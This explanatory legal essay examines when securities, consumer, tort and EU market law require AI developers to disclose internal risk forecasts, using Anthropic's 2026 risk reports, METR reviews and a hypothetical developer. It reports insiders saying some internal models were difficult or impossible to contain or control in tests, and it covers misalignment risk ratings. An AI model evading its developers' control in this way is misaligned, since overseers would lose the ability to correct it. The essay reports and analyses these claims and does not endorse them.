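# When AI developers' internal risk forecasts create obligations to disclose them

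## What risks do AI developers forecast, and to whom might they owe disclosure?

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, regularly estimate when a model will gain a dangerous ability, how likely it is to cause serious harm, and where their safeguards fall short. These estimates, when made inside the company, are internal risk forecasts, whether or not they are expressed as numbers. Developers publish only some of them. No general American law requires a company to publish every risk it foresees, but several narrower laws require it to disclose certain information to certain people. Most of these laws are older than the AI industry.

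In August 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, told the public that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Anthropic's safety policy uses a doubling of the pre-AI pace of progress as a threshold. Anthropic also showed a private version of the same report to METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

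The public sentence matched the company's best guess, but it left out how close that guess was to the threshold and that the company thought the threshold might already have been crossed. Whether Anthropic had to disclose this depends less on the forecast than on who was listening and what they stood to lose. A buyer of Anthropic's shares, a regulator entitled to a report, a customer relying on a safety claim and a bystander hurt by a model would each invoke a different body of law, with its own test.

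### Five kinds of forecast

Internal forecasts come in five kinds: dates for future capabilities, findings that a model is near a danger threshold, probabilities of harm, known gaps in safeguards, and employees' personal estimates. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains examples of several. It covers chemical and biological weapons, automated research, and misalignment, which is roughly when a model acts in ways that a fully informed person would find unethical, illegal or clearly objectionable.

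Anthropic's risk report contains few dates. Its misalignment assessment covered only models that already existed, though the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, wanted the company to project the risk from later models too. Anthropic's previous report, from February 2026, relied on something closer to a dated forecast. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the report's finding about how well models could do research rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff, with a three-month horizon. That short horizon makes the forecast easier to test than most of those discussed below.

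Threshold findings are more common because developers name in advance the capabilities that would call for stronger safeguards, then have to decide whether a model has them. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the release of a model called Astra in August because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. Anthropic faced a similar question about automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

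A developer can also change the threshold. Anthropic's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" an attacker. It now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic concedes its models may give relevant attackers significant uplift but holds that they fall short of the new threshold. Under the old wording, Anthropic would have come close to admitting that its models had crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz expects that when a model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, any developer will rewrite the threshold. He thinks developers should need a much stronger reason to do so, because a commitment is meant to hold when it is inconvenient. When a company says its models are "below the threshold",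 the phrase may therefore mean different things in different years.

The August report also covered Model 2, an internal model that Anthropic said it had no plans to release. The company told Axios that it was one of many exploratory versions never meant for release. Anthropic described Model 2 as a noticeable improvement on many internal tasks, and staff used it heavily, alongside the company's Mythos 5, for coding, autonomous work and generating data. It scored only about 1.5 points above Mythos 5 on Anthropic's general capability index, which Mowshowitz equates to a month's progress. The gap was wider on a test of substituting for Anthropic's own researchers, where Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. Model 2 had not been through the full set of tests that Anthropic runs before a release. Anthropic wrote that it was less confident in its assessment than in earlier reports, because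 its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities." Outsiders cannot test an internal model as they can a released one, so they depend almost entirely on what the developer chooses to tell them.

Developers usually express probabilities of harm in words. In a pilot report on misalignment, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), writing for Anthropic, put the risk of autonomous actions that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible." Anthropic rated the risk "very low" in February 2026 and raised the rating to "low" in August, citing recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. It also wrote that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'" and that the change reflected uncertainty. The decision was "genuinely contested inside the company," with senior people on both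 sides. This disagreement is public only because Anthropic gave a copy of Mythos 5 access to internal messages and documents, had it review the draft, and published the review. The disagreement complicates any legal argument about what "the company" believed, since Anthropic's senior staff evidently held conflicting views in July 2026.

Unlike the other kinds, known gaps in safeguards are mostly facts about the present or the past, combined with a forecast of what the gap might let through. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors rate and converse with its models. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so nobody noticed. Anthropic later reviewed the transcripts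 with another model, which flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 came from the company's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic judged it very unlikely that the lapse had raised real-world risk, but said the discovery pointed to "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us." It then retroactively raised its February rating for chemical and biological risk from "very low" to "low."

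The most dramatic forecasts are employees' personal estimates, which are also the least official. In September 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to align a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another research lead there, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports all three statements.

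### Established and alleged gaps

Hubinger's 10% and Anthropic's "low" are compatible because they cover different systems. Anthropic rated models that existed in July 2026, while Hubinger estimated what AI might do over ten years, mostly with systems that nobody has built. He also called the risk from current models "low", according to ZMINA's *Anthropic researcher puts risk of AI wiping out humanity at over 10%* (2026), which relays the BBC. The two ratings therefore don't show a gap between a private estimate and a public one.

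The doubling of research speed passes that test, since both versions of the report addressed the same question for the same period and an outside evaluator read both. The size of the gap is harder to judge from outside. METR also assessed the pace of Anthropic's work in October and found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (AP, 2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." That is a legitimate commercial reason, and arguably a safety reason too. But the redactions leave the public with a conclusion and little of the evidence for it, and METR noted that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly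 be interpreted in several ways.

Mythos 5's review of the August report shows another gap. The review described one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports" and objected that Anthropic had fully redacted one of the most informative incidents about how its models behave. Anthropic called the criticisms fair but published the report without fixing the problems. Its agreement gives the criticisms more weight, since a review that took an AI model 24 minutes would not count for much by itself.

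When Anthropic rated the risk "very low" in February, it had not considered its contractor platforms as a source of risk. The rating, since revised, was therefore wrong, but it did not contradict anything the company is known to have believed. METR (2026) criticized the reasoning in the same report, finding that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion of very low risk from automated research. Neither the revision nor the criticism is evidence that anyone held back a worse estimate.

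Other gaps are only alleged. Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" and that he hears "the same people express fear privately." He named nobody and produced no document. The broadest account is *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report of November 24. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies told Mills that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be safely released. They said the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Staff also told Mills they fear executives will choose profit over safety.

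OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and that it had been clear it might slow down or hold back even at a cost. With two dozen sources, the account may well be right about the mood, but it is weak evidence of a gap between what the companies say privately and publicly. Mills cites no public statement that contradicts the private fears, and quotes leaders of both companies warning in public about the pace of development. Some critics suspect the opposite gap, in which the companies exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and invite regulation that suits them.

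### The legal vocabulary

A duty to disclose is a legal obligation to reveal information even if nobody has asked for it. A company has this duty only where a rule creates it, and a worrying internal forecast does not automatically do so. If Anthropic had published nothing about the speed of its research, its silence would have been a pure omission, which is silence in circumstances that give it no special meaning. A half-truth is a statement that is literally true but misleading because of what it leaves out. The statement "Not yet by a factor of 2" may be one. The law treats half-truths more harshly than pure omissions, which gives a cautious company a reason to say less.

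A court would also consider whether the missing information was important enough. Securities law calls information "material" if a reasonable investor would think it significantly changes the total mix available. A plaintiff suing for securities fraud has to prove scienter, which means that the company intended to deceive or was highly reckless. In the case of the contractor platforms, if the people who wrote "very low" in February did not know that the filters were off, they did not intend to deceive anyone, and a plaintiff would have to argue that failing to look was itself reckless. Not every claim requires scienter. Someone injured by a product, for example, can often win by showing that the maker was careless.

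### Who might have a right to know

Consumers, including people and businesses that pay for a model or use it for free, can look to consumer protection law, which targets deceptive claims. The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general enforce most of it. A developer that calls a product safe when its own staff have concluded otherwise risks violating this law, whether or not it has shareholders.

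Developers must report certain information to regulators under statutes such as California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and the EU's AI Act. These laws come closest to requiring a developer to hand over a forecast itself.

AI models might harm many people who have never used them. Tort law, the rules on compensation for injury, protects these people, particularly through the duty to warn. This duty requires people to warn others of dangers they have created or sold and, in special relationships, of dangers posed by someone else. It is hard to apply to forecasts of catastrophe because it developed around identifiable products and identifiable victims, while Hubinger's estimate concerns a risk to everyone.

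Investors are covered by securities law, which has the most developed rules of the four bodies of law on what silence means. How much of it applies depends partly on whether a company has sold shares to the public. Anthropic has, and trades on Nasdaq, so it has had to publish a prospectus and now files regular reports. Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta have been listed for years, though AI is only part of their business. OpenAI still appears to be private, since Mills mentions Anthropic's listing but none by OpenAI. Companies can submit draft filings confidentially, so outsiders cannot always tell when one has started the process. If OpenAI is private, it would not have to make the public filings and so would not face Section 11, which makes a company liable for material misstatements and certain omissions in a registration statement without proof of intent. The main fraud rule,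 Rule 10b-5, would still apply because it covers any purchase or sale of a security, including shares in a private company.

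## When does US securities law require a company to break its silence?

The leading case on corporate silence is the Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Basic v. Levinson*. Basic spent two years in merger talks with Combustion Engineering and publicly denied them. Shareholders who had sold before the merger was announced sued. The appeals court found no general duty to disclose the talks, but held that any statement the company made could not be "so incomplete as to mislead." The Supreme Court stated the underlying rule in a footnote, which also treated "no comment" as equivalent to silence: "Silence, absent a duty to disclose, is not misleading under Rule 10b-5." A developer with no such duty can therefore decline to discuss whether its next model is near a danger threshold.

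### A duty to speak is not always enough

In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a company does not commit fraud merely by staying silent when a regulation requires it to disclose something, at least under the part of Rule 10b-5 that investors use most. *Basic* had left room to argue otherwise.

Macquarie owned a business that stored liquids, mainly a fuel oil containing about 3% sulfur. In 2016 a United Nations agency adopted a 0.5% cap on sulfur in shipping fuel, effective by 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the cap in its offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers were renting less storage, partly because the market for this high-sulfur oil was declining, and its shares fell about 41%. Moab, an investor, argued that Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules had required Macquarie to disclose the cap, and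 that investors could sue for fraud because it had not.

The justices unanimously disagreed. Rule 10b-5(b) prohibits false statements and the omission of facts needed to keep "statements made" from misleading investors. A plaintiff therefore has to identify a statement that the omission made misleading. In the opinion's example, a child who ate a whole cake tells a half-truth if he tells his parents he had dessert, but not if he says nothing. Moab argued that because investors know companies must report known trends, a report that omits one implies that none exists. The Court answered that this reasoning would turn every missing item into a half-truth and a rule against fraud into a disclosure requirement.

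Oddly, filing a partial discussion of a company's prospects may count as misleading for this purpose, but filing no discussion at all does not. The Court did not say what counts as a statement or when a statement becomes a half-truth. It also did not decide whether Rule 10b-5(a) and (c), which prohibit fraudulent schemes and practices, cover pure omissions. Plaintiffs will probably bring claims under those provisions.

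Investors who sue under Rule 10b-5 must have bought or sold the security. They must prove a material misstatement or misleading omission, scienter, reliance, and a loss that the deception caused. *Basic* made reliance much easier to prove for widely traded shares by letting courts presume that the market price reflected the false statement and that investors relied on the price. The SEC can also enforce the rule without having to show that anyone relied on the statement or lost money.

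### Registering shares

A company that wants to sell shares to the public normally has to file a registration statement, as Anthropic did on October 26 with its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The SEC's Regulation S-K sets out most of what the statement must contain. Two of the regulation's items matter most for internal risk forecasts.

Item 105 requires a company to discuss the material factors, known as risk factors, that make the investment speculative or risky. It sets no minimum probability, so an unlikely disaster can be a risk factor. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* reports more than 90 pages of risk disclosures in Anthropic's filing, including "existential risks to humanity."

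Item 303 requires a company to describe known trends or uncertainties that are "reasonably likely" to have a material effect on its revenue or income. Under SEC guidance, that threshold is higher than "remote" but lower than "more likely than not." If managers cannot tell whether an event is reasonably likely, they should assume it will happen and disclose it unless they conclude that a material effect is not reasonably likely. Managers at AI developers will often be in this position. Because Item 303 concerns the company's finances, it covers a forecast of harm to strangers only if the harm, or the effort to prevent it, would cost the company money.

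Neither item requires a company to publish the forecast itself. The company must disclose the risk, but it can do so in its own words and can usually leave out the memo and the percentage unless its disclosure would be misleading without them.

Investors can enforce these items through Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933. Unlike Rule 10b-5(b), Section 11 covers a pure omission if an SEC rule required the missing fact. Anyone who bought shares traceable to the registration statement can sue, whether they bought in the offering or later on the market. They must show that the statement contained a material misstatement or omission when it took effect, but they don't have to prove scienter or, usually, reliance. The company has almost no defense except that the buyer knew the truth, though it can reduce the damages by proving that something else caused the shares to fall. Directors and underwriters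 (the banks that sell the offering) can escape liability by showing that they investigated with reasonable care.

Because Item 303 covers only *known* uncertainties, a plaintiff relying on it still has to show that management knew of the uncertainty. A forecast that reached the chief executive is close to ideal evidence of that knowledge, but one that an engineer wrote and never sent to management may not be enough.

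### Periodic reports

Once its shares are public, a company must file annual and quarterly reports. The annual report must again include the disclosures required by Items 105 and 303, and each quarterly report must cover material changes since the last annual report. Between reports, the company must file a notice when certain listed events occur, usually within four business days. The list includes bankruptcy and a change of auditor, but not a worrying internal forecast.

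Section 11 does not apply to an ordinary quarterly report. If a developer leaves a known uncertainty out of one and says nothing else on the subject, *Macquarie* bars investors from suing under Rule 10b-5(b). If the report discusses the subject but leaves out the unfavorable facts, investors can sue, though they must still prove scienter and the other elements of the claim. The SEC can act in either case, because it can enforce its reporting rules directly and does not need to prove that the company meant to deceive.

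The *Macquarie* opinion cited the SEC's enforcement power in response to the concern that companies would otherwise have broad immunity. How well that power addresses the concern depends on whether the SEC uses it. Hodgkins, in *SEC's History Undercuts Its 'Back To Basics' Rationale*, argues that the agency's decision to concentrate on fraud over technical violations has led to a "drastic decline in enforcement activity." An Item 303 omission without a misleading statement looks much like a technical violation, so the SEC may for now be reluctant to enforce the duty that private plaintiffs are least able to enforce.

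### When the company trades in its own shares

Under the "disclose or abstain" rule, an insider who knows something material that the market does not must either disclose it or refrain from trading. In *Chiarella v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court traced this duty to a relationship of trust, such as the one between a company's insiders and its shareholders. Vincent Chiarella worked for a printer and had deduced the names of takeover targets from documents he handled. He owed no such duty to the shareholders who sold him their stock, so the Court reversed his conviction.

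Lower courts have generally treated a company that buys back its own shares as an insider. A developer with an alarming or exciting forecast should therefore publish its substance before trading, delay the trade, or use a trading plan adopted before it had the forecast. Investors who traded at about the same time can sue, but they must show that the company knew the information and that it was material. A federal statute caps their recovery at the profit the company made or the loss it avoided. *Macquarie* probably does not change any of this, because the fraud lies in the trade rather than in a misleading statement.

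### Speaking, correcting and updating

Frontier developers are most likely to trigger a duty to disclose by speaking on a subject, because they publish so much about safety. A company that discusses a risk must disclose enough to keep its statements from misleading investors. Even a blog post or safety report written for other readers can support a securities claim if investors would rely on it. Opinions and forward-looking statements have separate protections.

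Under the SEC's Regulation FD, a listed company that privately gives material news to a fund manager must also make it public. Only the SEC can enforce this rule. It does not apply when an outside evaluator such as METR receives a confidential report to check the company's safety claims.

Most courts that have considered the question hold that a company must correct a statement it made in good faith but later learns was false when made. Anthropic's February 2026 rating of chemical and biological risk closely fits this pattern, because the filters on its contractor platforms were already off when it published the rating. Anthropic revised the rating publicly. If a company in its position had kept quiet, investors who traded after the company learned the truth could have sued, but they would have had to prove that the error was material and that the later silence was deliberate or highly reckless.

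Courts disagree about whether a company must update a statement that was true when made but later became false. Suppose a developer says in August that AI has not yet doubled the speed of its research, and in November the speed doubles. Whether the developer has to update its August statement depends partly on where an investor sues.

The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court based in Chicago, has rejected a duty to update. In *Gallagher v. Abbott Laboratories* (2001), Abbott received a warning letter from the Food and Drug Administration about a week after filing its annual report and did not tell investors for months. Judge Frank Easterbrook wrote, "We do not have a system of continuous disclosure," and declined to create one by requiring companies to revise a report that was true when they filed it.

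The Second Circuit in New York and the Third Circuit in Philadelphia recognize a narrow duty to update earlier statements. In *In re Time Warner* (1993), the Second Circuit held that a company that had promoted one plan for reducing its debt might have to disclose that it was seriously considering an alternative that would hurt shareholders. In *Weiner v. Quaker Oats* (1997), the Third Circuit allowed a claim against a company that had repeated a debt target while planning an acquisition that would push its debt above that target. Both cases involved specific statements that investors would naturally assume still held, and neither court would require a company to update every forecast. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, does not appear to have settled the question.

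The Seventh Circuit's view fits the text of Rule 10b-5(b) better, since under the rule, whether a statement is misleading depends on the circumstances in which the company made it. The practical difference may be small for a developer that speaks often, because each new report or interview is a new statement, and any court would treat repeating an outdated reassurance as an ordinary half-truth or lie.

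### What binds a private developer

For a private company, Rule 10b-5 is the most important rule. In a typical funding round, the buyers are institutions and wealthy individuals. The law presumes they can look after themselves, and SEC rules don't require the company to give them any particular information, so they have to ask for it. If the company answers with a half-truth, they can sue, but they must prove that they personally relied on it, because private shares have no efficient market price from which a court could presume reliance.

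Investors in private companies often negotiate better protection. A share purchase agreement can include a promise that the company has disclosed every material risk, and breaking that promise, even unintentionally, is a breach of contract. For sales in California, state law also lets a buyer sue the seller over a material half-truth without proving reliance, and the seller must prove that it took reasonable care.

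Employees usually have less bargaining power, but Rule 701 can require a company to disclose risks to them. The rule lets a private company pay staff in stock without registering it. If the company issues more than $10 million of stock this way in 12 months, the threshold the SEC set in 2018, it must give recipients recent financial statements and information about the investment's risks a reasonable time before the sale. For stock options, that means before employees exercise them. A frontier developer that pays its staff largely in stock will easily exceed $10 million.

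A company that fails to deliver the disclosures the rule requires loses its exemption for the whole offering, and employees who bought shares can demand their money back without proving fraud. In 2005, the SEC brought a case against Google over more than $80 million in options that it had issued before going public without giving employees the required financial information. Google had believed that disclosing the information would put it at a strategic disadvantage. It settled without admitting wrongdoing and paid no fine.

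Private companies also trade in their own shares. Stiefel Laboratories, a family-run skincare company, bought back stock from employees at a low valuation before GlaxoSmithKline acquired the company in 2009 at several times that price per share. The SEC sued in 2011. A former employee won a jury verdict, which a federal appeals court upheld in 2014. Stiefel had withheld good news, but AI forecasts can contain good or bad news, and the difference matters.

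### One forecast on four occasions

Corvane is a hypothetical private AI developer. In January, its safety team tells the chief executive that there is a 30% chance its next model will cross the company's biological weapons threshold before the safeguards are ready. If that happens, Corvane will have to shelve a release that accounts for half its planned revenue. We assume that a court would find this information material.

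In March, Corvane raises money from venture funds. It is allowed to say nothing about the forecast, but its presentation gives a release date and calls safety testing "on track," and omitting the forecast makes those statements half-truths. A fund that relied on the presentation could sue under Rule 10b-5, with the January memo as its main evidence of scienter. If the contract promised full disclosure, the fund could also sue for breach without having to prove intent.

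In June, outside investors buy shares from Corvane's employees. Corvane is not trading, so its duty is to avoid misleading the buyers in any documents it sends them. Employees who have read the memo are insiders selling on bad news, so they should disclose the news or abstain from selling. If Corvane bought the shares itself, it would have the same duty, but the sellers would not have been harmed, because they would have received more than their shares were worth. If the memo had instead predicted a lucrative breakthrough, a Corvane buyback would resemble Stiefel's. Any large stock grants that year also require a Rule 701 package describing the risk.

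When Corvane goes public in September, it must describe the danger of a shelved release as a risk factor. A 30% chance of losing half its planned revenue is probably also "reasonably likely", so Item 303 would require disclosure too. If Corvane leaves the risk out and its shares later fall on the news, buyers who can trace their shares to the offering can sue under Section 11 without showing that Corvane meant to hide anything.

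Suppose Corvane discloses the risk properly, and in the next quarter the team raises its estimate to 50%. If Corvane buys no shares and makes no statements about safety, it can keep the new figure private until its quarterly report is due, though a court that recognizes a duty to update might require earlier disclosure if it considers the original disclosure specific enough. The report must cover the change if it is material. If the report omits the change, the SEC can act, but private investors probably can't sue. Investors can sue if the report states that Corvane's risks have not materially changed.

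### Continuous disclosure in Europe

In the EU, by contrast, Article 17 of the Market Abuse Regulation requires a company to publish inside information that directly concerns it "as soon as possible." Inside information is precise, not yet public, and likely to significantly affect the price of the company's securities if published. The duty doesn't depend on a share sale, a quarterly report or an earlier statement.

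A forecast can qualify, because the definition includes events that may reasonably be expected to happen. In *Geltl v Daimler* (2012), decided under an earlier directive with similar wording, the EU's Court of Justice interpreted this as requiring a "realistic prospect" that the event will happen. It also held that a potential effect on the price, however large, cannot make up for a low probability. American courts weigh the two together when they assess materiality. In Europe, Corvane's 50% estimate would probably qualify, but a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe probably would not.

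A company may delay publication if it has a legitimate interest in doing so and can keep the information confidential. Since June 2026, the information must also not contrast with the company's latest public communication on the same matter. A developer that has reassured the public therefore cannot delay publication when its own forecast contradicts that reassurance. National regulators enforce Article 17, and whether investors can claim damages depends on national law. A German statute allows such claims.

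Article 17 binds companies that have sought or approved trading of their shares or bonds on an EU market, so it does not cover a developer listed only on Nasdaq. Nasdaq's own rule requires prompt disclosure of material information except in unusual circumstances, which makes it closer to Article 17 than the US law that can be enforced in court. But the exchange enforces this rule, with reprimands or delisting, and courts have generally not let investors sue over it.

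### Changes at the SEC

The SEC is reconsidering much of this system. In January 2026 it announced a review of all of Regulation S-K, according to DLA Piper's *SEC proposes comprehensive reform of Regulation S-K* (2026). JD Supra's *SEC Proposes Comprehensive Reform Of Regulation S-K* reports that the SEC took comments until April 13 on how to focus disclosure on material information. The first detailed proposal to follow, the SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), would amend six items of Regulation S-K, but not Item 105 or Item 303.

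Other proposals would reduce how much companies report, or how often. Baker McKenzie's *United States SEC proposes significant public offering reforms* (2026) describes a plan, published on May 19, to extend lighter disclosure requirements to most public companies. Since eligibility depends partly on size, the largest developers are the least likely to benefit. A separate proposal from the SEC (2026) would let companies report every six months instead of every three. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) still described it as a proposal on November 24, and the Wharton professors it features think the SEC understates the harms. The change would double the time Corvane could withhold the 50% estimate.

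A policy already in effect may matter more. For decades, the SEC's staff discouraged companies from going public with bylaws that require shareholders to settle disputes in private arbitration instead of suing. The SEC announced in *Acceleration of Effectiveness of Registration Statements* (2025) that such clauses would no longer affect its decisions on registration, but it took no position on whether any particular clause is enforceable.

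SpaceX became the first major company to use the new freedom, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX Becomes the First Major IPO Issuer* (2026). Its bylaws send shareholder disputes to the Texas Business Court, and only disputes that court cannot hear go to arbitration. Law professor Mohsen Manesh explains in Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* (2026) that Rule 10b-5 claims go to arbitration because federal courts have exclusive jurisdiction over them, so the Texas court cannot hear them. Section 11 claims stay in the Texas court. Shareholders cannot bring a class action in either place.

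The ban on class actions matters more than the arbitration requirement. An investor who lost $2,000 because a developer hid a forecast will rarely sue alone, but a million such investors can afford to sue together. Before the offering, a group of investors objected in a letter quoted by Fortune (2026) that the arrangement removed "the lawsuit structure essential to remedying widespread harms." Manesh thinks the ban is legally secure in arbitration, where federal law supports it, but less secure for claims that stay in court.

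Anthropic could not easily copy SpaceX in requiring shareholders to arbitrate, because it is a Delaware corporation and SpaceX is a Texas one. The SEC acknowledged that a 2025 amendment to Delaware law may prohibit such clauses, but Consumer Finance Monitor notes that a court might find that federal arbitration law overrides the amendment. In an abstract on Legal Theory Blog, *Kahan & Rock on Delaware's Newest Dilemma* (2026), law professors Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock conclude that bylaws and charters forcing shareholders to arbitrate their own claims are either invalid or of uncertain validity under current law. They expect some states to permit these clauses to attract companies, and they recommend that Delaware do so too, but only for clauses in charters, which a board cannot amend without shareholder approval.

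## When is a forecast of danger material to investors?

The Corvane example assumed that a 30% chance of losing half the company's planned revenue was material, and few judges would disagree. It is harder to judge whether forecasts of AI catastrophe are material, because they usually combine a small probability with an enormous loss.

The Supreme Court set the basic test in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976). National Industries had bought 34% of TSC, and the two companies jointly asked TSC's shareholders to approve National's acquisition of the rest. A shareholder sued because their joint statement left out several facts, including a bank's view that part of the payment was worth less than its market price. The appeals court held that a fact is material if a reasonable shareholder "might" consider it important. The justices thought this standard was too low. Justice Thurgood Marshall warned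 in the opinion that managers afraid of being sued would bury shareholders "in an avalanche of trivial information."

The Court instead required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider the fact important, or would think it significantly altered the "total mix" of available information. A shareholder who sues doesn't have to prove that the fact would have changed anyone's vote. By the appeals court's calculation, the bank's valuation cut the premium on TSC's common stock from 22% to 2%. The justices still refused to find the omission material without a trial, partly because other reasonable calculations gave a higher premium. A developer with an ambiguous forecast often won't be able to predict whether a court would find it material.

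In *Basic*, the Supreme Court adopted the same test for Rule 10b-5 and said that, for events that may never happen, courts must balance the probability of the event against its magnitude for the company. Being bought out in a merger is a small company's "death", so merger talks can become material early, even though most early talks fail. By the same logic, a forecast of an incident that could put a developer out of business can be material at a lower probability than a forecast of a lost contract.

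The justices also held that a company's reasons for secrecy don't affect whether information is material. Anthropic's concern about helping competitors may be a good reason to redact a report, but it doesn't make the redacted figures less important to investors.

### Evidence short of proof

In *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), the Supreme Court considered how strong the evidence of a danger has to be. Matrixx sold Zicam, a cold remedy that brought in about 70% of its revenue, and told investors in October 2003 to expect revenue growth of 50% to 80%. Cooley's *Supreme Court Rejects Bright Line Test for Materiality* recounts the investors' allegation that Matrixx already knew of dozens of reports linking Zicam to a lost sense of smell. Matrixx's filings warned that product liability claims could hurt the business, but did not mention that two users had already sued.

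Matrixx argued that such reports could not be material unless they showed a statistically significant link, meaning one unlikely to arise by chance. Its best argument was that this rule would be predictable. According to SCOTUSblog's *Opinion analysis* (2011), Matrixx said drug companies receive thousands of reports of possible side effects each year and asked how they were supposed to guess which ones to disclose.

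The justices unanimously rejected the proposed rule. Doctors and the Food and Drug Administration act on evidence that falls short of statistical significance, so reasonable investors may too. But the existence of the reports was not enough by itself, since people who take a medicine also fall ill for other reasons. A court has to consider the reports' source, content and context. The Court held only that the investors' allegations were strong enough for the case to continue.

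A developer can't dismiss an alarming result just because it came from a few test runs. Repeated failures across several kinds of test might well be material if the team reporting them has been right in its earlier warnings, though a single strange transcript rarely would be.

### Two percent of a trillion dollars

Suppose a hypothetical developer is worth $1 trillion, and its safety team privately estimates a 2% chance of an incident that would destroy 60% of the company's value. The expected loss is 2% of $600 billion, which is $12 billion, or 1.2% of the company's value. If the team instead estimated a 0.1% chance of an event that would destroy the company's entire value, the expected loss would be $1 billion, or 0.1%.

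Comparing these products with a fixed percentage can miss risks that matter to investors. Accountants have long used 5% as a rule of thumb, and by that standard neither forecast would be material. But neither would a 4% chance of total ruin, even though its expected loss is $40 billion and hardly any investor would be indifferent to it.

Even for ordinary accounting errors, the SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999) accepts a 5% threshold only as a first step and warns that exclusive reliance on any numerical threshold "has no basis in the accounting literature or the law." A small misstatement may be material if it turns a loss into a profit, hides a change in a trend, affects compliance with regulations, or concerns a part of the business that management has called important. If managers expect a strong market reaction, they should take that into account too.

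The bulletin gives the staff's views and is not a rule. It concerns errors in financial statements, and the staff stated in the Federal Register (1999) that it is not definitive guidance on materiality in other contexts. It doesn't directly govern safety forecasts, but the staff drew its reasoning from *TSC*, which does.

Expected loss is also a poor measure of what investors care about. A certain bill for $12 billion has the same expected cost as a 2% chance of losing $600 billion, but a trillion-dollar company could survive the bill more easily than the loss. A forecast with no time period is hard to evaluate, because a 2% chance each year grows to about 18% over ten years.

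Most importantly, expected loss doesn't account for what investors already believe. If the share price reflects a 1% chance of the incident, learning that the company's own figure is 2% should lower the company's value by another $6 billion. If the price reflects a 3% chance, learning the same figure should raise the company's value. The "total mix" test accounts for this difference, unlike a fixed percentage threshold for expected loss.

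A court would probably find the 2% forecast material, although none appears to have decided a case like it. A court could decide either way on the 0.1% forecast. In *Basic*, the Court looked for signs of interest in the merger at the top of the company, such as board resolutions and instructions to bankers. A board's decision to delay a release or buy insurance because of the forecast might be similar evidence here. Directors who made such a decision would struggle to argue later that no reasonable investor would have cared about the forecast.

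### Uncertain, shared and familiar risks

If the safety team estimates the probability at between 0.1% and 10%, the expected loss from the same incident is between $600 million and $60 billion. The company could argue that such a vague estimate is almost useless to investors and might mislead them if published. The Court heard a similar argument in *Basic*, where the defendants feared that news of tentative merger talks would create false optimism, and it refused to treat investors as unable to understand probabilities. A wide range is a reason to disclose the uncertainty along with the estimate, not to treat the estimate as immaterial. The most important thing the company knows may be that it cannot rule out a 10% chance of disaster. It would have a stronger case for dismissing an engineer's guess with no stated method.

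A risk that a company shares with its competitors can still be material, because investors can avoid the whole industry. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could lead to a public backlash and sweeping regulation that would hurt its own business. It is harder to determine whether a company knows anything about a shared risk that investors don't. A developer usually has little inside knowledge of a rival's safeguards. But if its tests reveal a flaw that probably affects every model built in a similar way, it has learned something about the entire industry, and the flaw is no less important to its shareholders because rivals have it too.

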